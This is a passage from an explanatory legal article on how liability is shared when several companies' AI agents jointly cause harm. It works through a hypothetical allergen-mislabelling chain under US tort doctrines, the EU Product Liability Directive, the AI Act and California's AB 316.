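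The hardest cases are in open environments, where an AI agent may have no identifiable person behind it to take its share of the responsibility. But the kitchen chose to buy from a seller it could not identify, and it could have foreseen that nobody would answer for the result. It is reasonable to expect a business that brings an unknown agent into its chain to take on that agent's share of the repair, even if the business deserves no blame for what the agent did.

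## Who is legally liable along the chain?

Civil law is mainly about compensation, unlike the criminal prosecution of SabreTech. A court can order a firm to pay the curry customer's hospital bill without deciding who is morally to blame, but it needs a legal reason to hold that firm liable, usually a defective product or careless conduct. Such a reason can be hard to find in a composition hazard because each firm can show that its own part was sound.

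### The American rule on component parts

American law has a rule for almost exactly this situation, called the component parts rule. A company that sells a sound part is generally not liable if someone else builds it into a dangerous product. The seller is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it played a substantial role in fitting the part into the product's design, that role made the product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

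The leading statement of the rule is in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a scholarly summary of the law that courts can adopt. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted the rule in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), a case about an accident that closely resembles a composition hazard. In 1996, a metal press at a microwave oven factory in Memphis crushed Davis's hand, and he lost three fingers and half a thumb.

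Each press had a light curtain, a beam that stopped the line if anything interrupted it. A company called Orii had designed the layout to the factory owner's specifications and put a robot inside the area protected by the last press's curtain, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. Davis reached between the posts of the disabled curtain to remove some scrap metal, and a colleague restarted the line from a master control panel. Davis's own expert criticised the line as a whole, not the press.

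A federal trial court found that Komatsu's presses had not been unreasonably dangerous when they left the factory, and ruled for the company. The appeals court then asked Tennessee's highest court whether state law included the component parts rule. The Tennessee court said it did, and that every court presented with the issue had adopted the rule. The Tennessee court didn't decide whether Davis, who had already settled with Orii, should win.

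The main argument for the rule is that suppliers would otherwise have to hire experts to check machines they had no part in designing. A supplier can lose the rule's protection if it helps choose the component for the finished product or helps adapt the product to fit the component. It does not lose protection just by building a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice.

Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025), a standard jury instruction, the injured person has to prove that one of the exceptions applies. Contaminated raw materials also count as defective under the instruction, so the rule would not protect someone who sold poisonous solvent as glycerine. It might well protect the suppliers in the metformin case if their ingredients were sound and the impurity formed only when the ingredients were combined. For composition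 hazards, the rule tends to leave the injured person to sue the company that assembled the finished product.

### A duty to warn about someone else's part

A supplier may still have to warn people about what others will add to its product. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019) concerned two Navy veterans who developed cancer after exposure to asbestos on ships. Their families sued the makers of pumps, blowers and turbines. The makers had delivered much of this equipment without asbestos, which the Navy added later. The families apparently thought they couldn't sue the Navy, and the asbestos manufacturers had gone bankrupt.

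Lower courts had taken three approaches. Some required a warning whenever a company could foresee that people would use its product with a dangerous part. Others never held a company liable for parts that someone else made and added. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court chose a position in between. A manufacturer must warn users if all of these are true:

- Its product requires the other part in order to work as intended.
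- It knows, or has reason to know, that the combined product is likely to be dangerous in its intended uses.
- It has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

The majority rejected a test based on foreseeability alone because companies would have to imagine every possible combination and would give users too many warnings. The Court sent the case back to the trial court to apply the new test, so it didn't find the manufacturers liable. It also limited the test to maritime law.

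Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought even this test went too far. He asked whether a seller of hot dog buns would have to warn about the health risks of processed meat, and how courts would decide whether a product "requires" a part or the part is merely convenient.

The decision is of limited use for composition hazards. Asbestos is dangerous by itself, and the test applies only if the manufacturer had reason to know about the danger. In the curry kitchen, the warehouse's filing system works without an out-of-date recipe record. Even a court that extended the test beyond ships would probably find that the warehouse had no duty to warn.

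### Who could have prevented it most cheaply?

Both sides in *DeVries* cited *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), in which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", roughly whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The majority thought the equipment makers were often better placed to warn because they knew what the combined product would be. Gorsuch, however, thought each manufacturer was best placed to warn about its own product, and that sharing the duty would weaken its incentive to do so.

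Suppose preventing the mislabelled curry would cost the spice buyer $40,000 a year in lost orders, the cook $8,000, the labeller $5,000, and the warehouse $500 for new product codes. The warehouse is the cheapest cost avoider, but if it doesn't know what the other firms do with its codes, it has no reason to spend the $500.

In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the principle to cover this difficulty. They recommended holding liable whoever can best compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the result. Here that is probably the company that sells the curry, because it can find out how the other firms work and pay the warehouse $500 to change its rule.

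### Several firms, one injury

More than one firm may be liable for the same injury. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them, and the firm that pays can try to recover part of it from the others. Under several liability, each firm owes only its own share. The difference matters most when one of the firms can't pay.

Suppose a court awards the customer $100,000 for medical bills and lost earnings and $200,000 for pain and suffering. It finds the kitchen 60% at fault and the warehouse 40%, but the kitchen is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the warehouse pays all $300,000. Under several liability, it pays $120,000, and the customer does not recover the rest. American states differ, and some mix the two. In most negligence cases in California, liability is joint for financial losses but several for pain and suffering, so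 the warehouse would pay $100,000 plus 40% of $200,000, or $180,000.

Joint and several liability helps a customer collect from firms that are already liable, but it can't make a firm liable for a step that was neither careless nor defective.

Courts have also relaxed the rules for people who can't prove which defendant hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not fired that shot. If neither could, both were liable.

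In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court faced a harder version of the problem. Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed cancer because her mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriages. About 200 companies had made DES, often to an identical formula, and she couldn't identify the one that supplied her mother. That company might not have been among those she sued. The court let her sue manufacturers that together had a substantial share of the market. A company with 10% of the market would owe about 10% of the damages unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills her mother took.

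With complete logs, the curry customer can prove that all four steps contributed, but may not be able to prove that anyone did something wrong. Both hunters in *Summers*, by contrast, had been careless. That case might help if two firms had each carelessly deleted allergen warnings and nobody could tell which firm removed the one about mustard. *Sindell* is a poor fit for agents that do different jobs, because they aren't interchangeable like pills from different factories.

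### The EU's new rules on defective products

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, manufacturers are liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date changed from 9 December by the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive.

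The EU's product liability directive (Council of the EU, 2024) expressly counts software as a product, so someone injured by a defective AI agent can claim against its developer. Free and open-source software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to personal property or data. Only people can claim, not companies, so a kitchen couldn't use it to recover the cost of a recall.

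If a defective component makes a product defective, the injured person can usually claim from the manufacturers of both. They are jointly and severally liable, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. A contract between them can't reduce what they owe the injured person, but it can protect a small software firm from a later claim by the manufacturer that built its software into a product.

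The maker of a component has a defence, similar to the American component parts rule, if the problem came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. But when judging whether a product is defective, courts must also consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A court could therefore find a component defective because of a combination its maker should have expected, even if the component works perfectly alone. This provision would be harder to apply to a combination nobody could have expected.

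The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, for example by lacking logging the law requires.

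In very complex cases, the injured person may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. For example, someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain its inner workings. The company can try to rebut any such presumption.

A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the company knew. In a case like valsartan, the unexplained peaks in the 2012 test results would make this defence harder to prove. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

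### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties that regulators enforce, partly through fines. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act divides these duties among companies that develop general-purpose AI models, companies that provide AI systems, and "deployers", which use the systems. The Act gives injured people no right to sue over a breach of it, although they can sue under other laws.

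The most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A company that puts its own name on such a system or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 25*. The same happens if a company changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Under a 2026 amendment, the original provider must then share technical documentation and known failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

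That amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. It also postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. Filing spices and printing food labels don't obviously belong to any of these areas, so the high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply to the kitchen's agents even then.

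Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's division of duties suits AI agents badly. A model's developer can't foresee every risk that arises when another company connects the model to particular tools, and that company may not know enough about the model to manage those risks. Companies that make only the tools are neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act relies mainly on contracts to make them share information. Providers must report serious incidents once they establish a causal link to their system, but that link is hard to establish when the harm comes from an interaction.

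This criticism applies directly to composition hazards. The Product Liability Directive partly fills the gap by letting people claim against the maker of a defective software tool. But a tool that works as specified, and whose dangerous combinations nobody could have expected, would probably fall outside both laws. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report, though someone there would still have to compare the reports.

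### California and the excuse that the AI did it

California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) has applied since 1 January 2026. Under this law, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

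The law therefore removes one defence, but it doesn't make anyone liable or say how several companies should share a loss. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, argues that the law assumes a single AI system with an identifiable developer, and that it leaves unclear which company loses the defence when three companies' agents interact.

On that last point the wording seems clearer than she suggests, since it covers every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI in question. The harder case is a warehouse that blames the printing firm's agent. The warehouse may argue that the printing firm was at fault, but the text is unclear on whether it may argue that the agent acted on its own and no company was at fault.

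### The spice chain with one owner and with four

If one company owns the whole kitchen, the customer has a fairly simple claim. Under the EU directive, the company is the manufacturer of the curry, and the court assesses the label along with the food. EU law requires food companies to declare mustard, so the court would presume that the curry was defective. The court would also presume the causal link, because an allergic reaction is a typical result of an undeclared allergen. The customer would not have to work out which agent went wrong.

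An American customer would have a harder case, because mustard is not among the nine major allergens in American law. The customer would have to persuade the court that the curry needed a warning. In California, the company could not use its agents' autonomy as a defense. It would also struggle to pass the cost to the agents' developer, because the agents followed their instructions.

Suppose a spice importer, a warehouse, a kitchen and a label printer are separate companies, each using its own AI agent. The kitchen sells the curry under its own name. The table shows each company's likely legal position.

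| Firm | American law | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Spice importer | Probably protected by the component parts rule, because the spice was sound and the data sheet correct | Probably not liable, because the spice was not defective |
| Warehouse | Usually liable only if negligent, because it sells a service | Probably outside the directive, so national negligence law applies |
| Kitchen | Liable if the curry was defective | Liable as the manufacturer |
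| Label printer | Probably protected if it printed what the kitchen specified | Could argue that the problem came from the kitchen's instructions |

The kitchen is the obvious defendant under both systems, although it never chose the warehouse's filing rule. It could try to recover any damages it paid from the warehouse, but its success would depend mainly on their contract and on whether the warehouse was careless. If the kitchen went bankrupt, the customer might have nobody else to claim from.

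A good contract would require the warehouse to report any substitute filed under an old code, and would state who pays if the warehouse fails to. If the importer bought the spice from an anonymous AI agent on the internet, nobody could enforce such a contract against the seller.

The kitchen is easy to identify because it sells a physical product. In purely digital work, an orchestrator might choose agents from several companies while the job runs. Srinivasan points out that the component parts rule assumes someone selected the parts in advance. It is unclear whether the orchestrator's developer would count as the assembler of a combination it never specified.

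She wants the law to require the kind of handoff records and agent identities that Reid and colleagues recommend, and to set explicit rules for sharing liability. One option is to presume that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility unless it can show otherwise. That would give injured people someone to sue, but it could hold the wrong company responsible. If a business gives a well-designed orchestrator a bad filing rule, the business is better placed than the developer to prevent the harm.

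### Strict liability or negligence?

The main dispute about AI liability is whether companies should pay for any harm their systems cause (strict liability) or only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented (negligence). The choice matters especially for composition hazards, because every firm may have taken reasonable care over its own step.

An American test of negligence, set out by Judge Learned Hand in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose the warehouse could prevent a $300,000 injury by spending $500 on new codes. It knows little about the rest of the chain and reasonably puts the chance of that injury at 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is $30, so the warehouse isn't negligent if it doesn't buy the codes. Someone who could see the whole chain might put the chance at 1 in 50. The expected loss would then be $6,000,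 and not spending the $500 would be negligent. Dividing the work among separate firms can therefore leave no firm negligent, even though the danger is the same.

Under strict liability, a company would have to pay for harm it caused even if it had met the usual standard of care. Supporters argue that this gives companies a reason to look for dangers that nobody has identified yet. It also spares injured people from having to prove what a careful AI company would have done when such standards are still developing.

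Opponents reply that a company can't prevent a danger that nobody could have discovered, so in those cases strict liability would work only as insurance. The cost could discourage useful products, especially if it also fell on the makers of safe components. Gorsuch objected similarly in *DeVries*, warning against making everyone pay for other people's mistakes. Negligence gives companies a reason to be careful, because they can avoid liability by taking reasonable care.

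Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks American courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior of Drexel University thinks the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy their models may deserve a share.

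Strict liability and negligence are also more similar than they sound. The EU directive doesn't require proof of carelessness, but it does require a defect, and it exempts companies from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered. For the spice chain, strict liability for the kitchen and negligence for the other firms seems reasonable, because the kitchen can raise its prices slightly to cover the risk and can demand changes from its suppliers. This arrangement works less well if no company sells the finished result.

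No court appears to have decided how several companies should share liability when their AI agents each worked as intended but caused harm together. The pending American cases that Axios describes mostly concern a single company's product, such as ChatGPT. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack, but the agents in that attack also belonged to one company. European courts have yet to decide how far a component's maker must anticipate combinations with other products, because the new directive doesn't cover products placed on the market before 9 December 2026.
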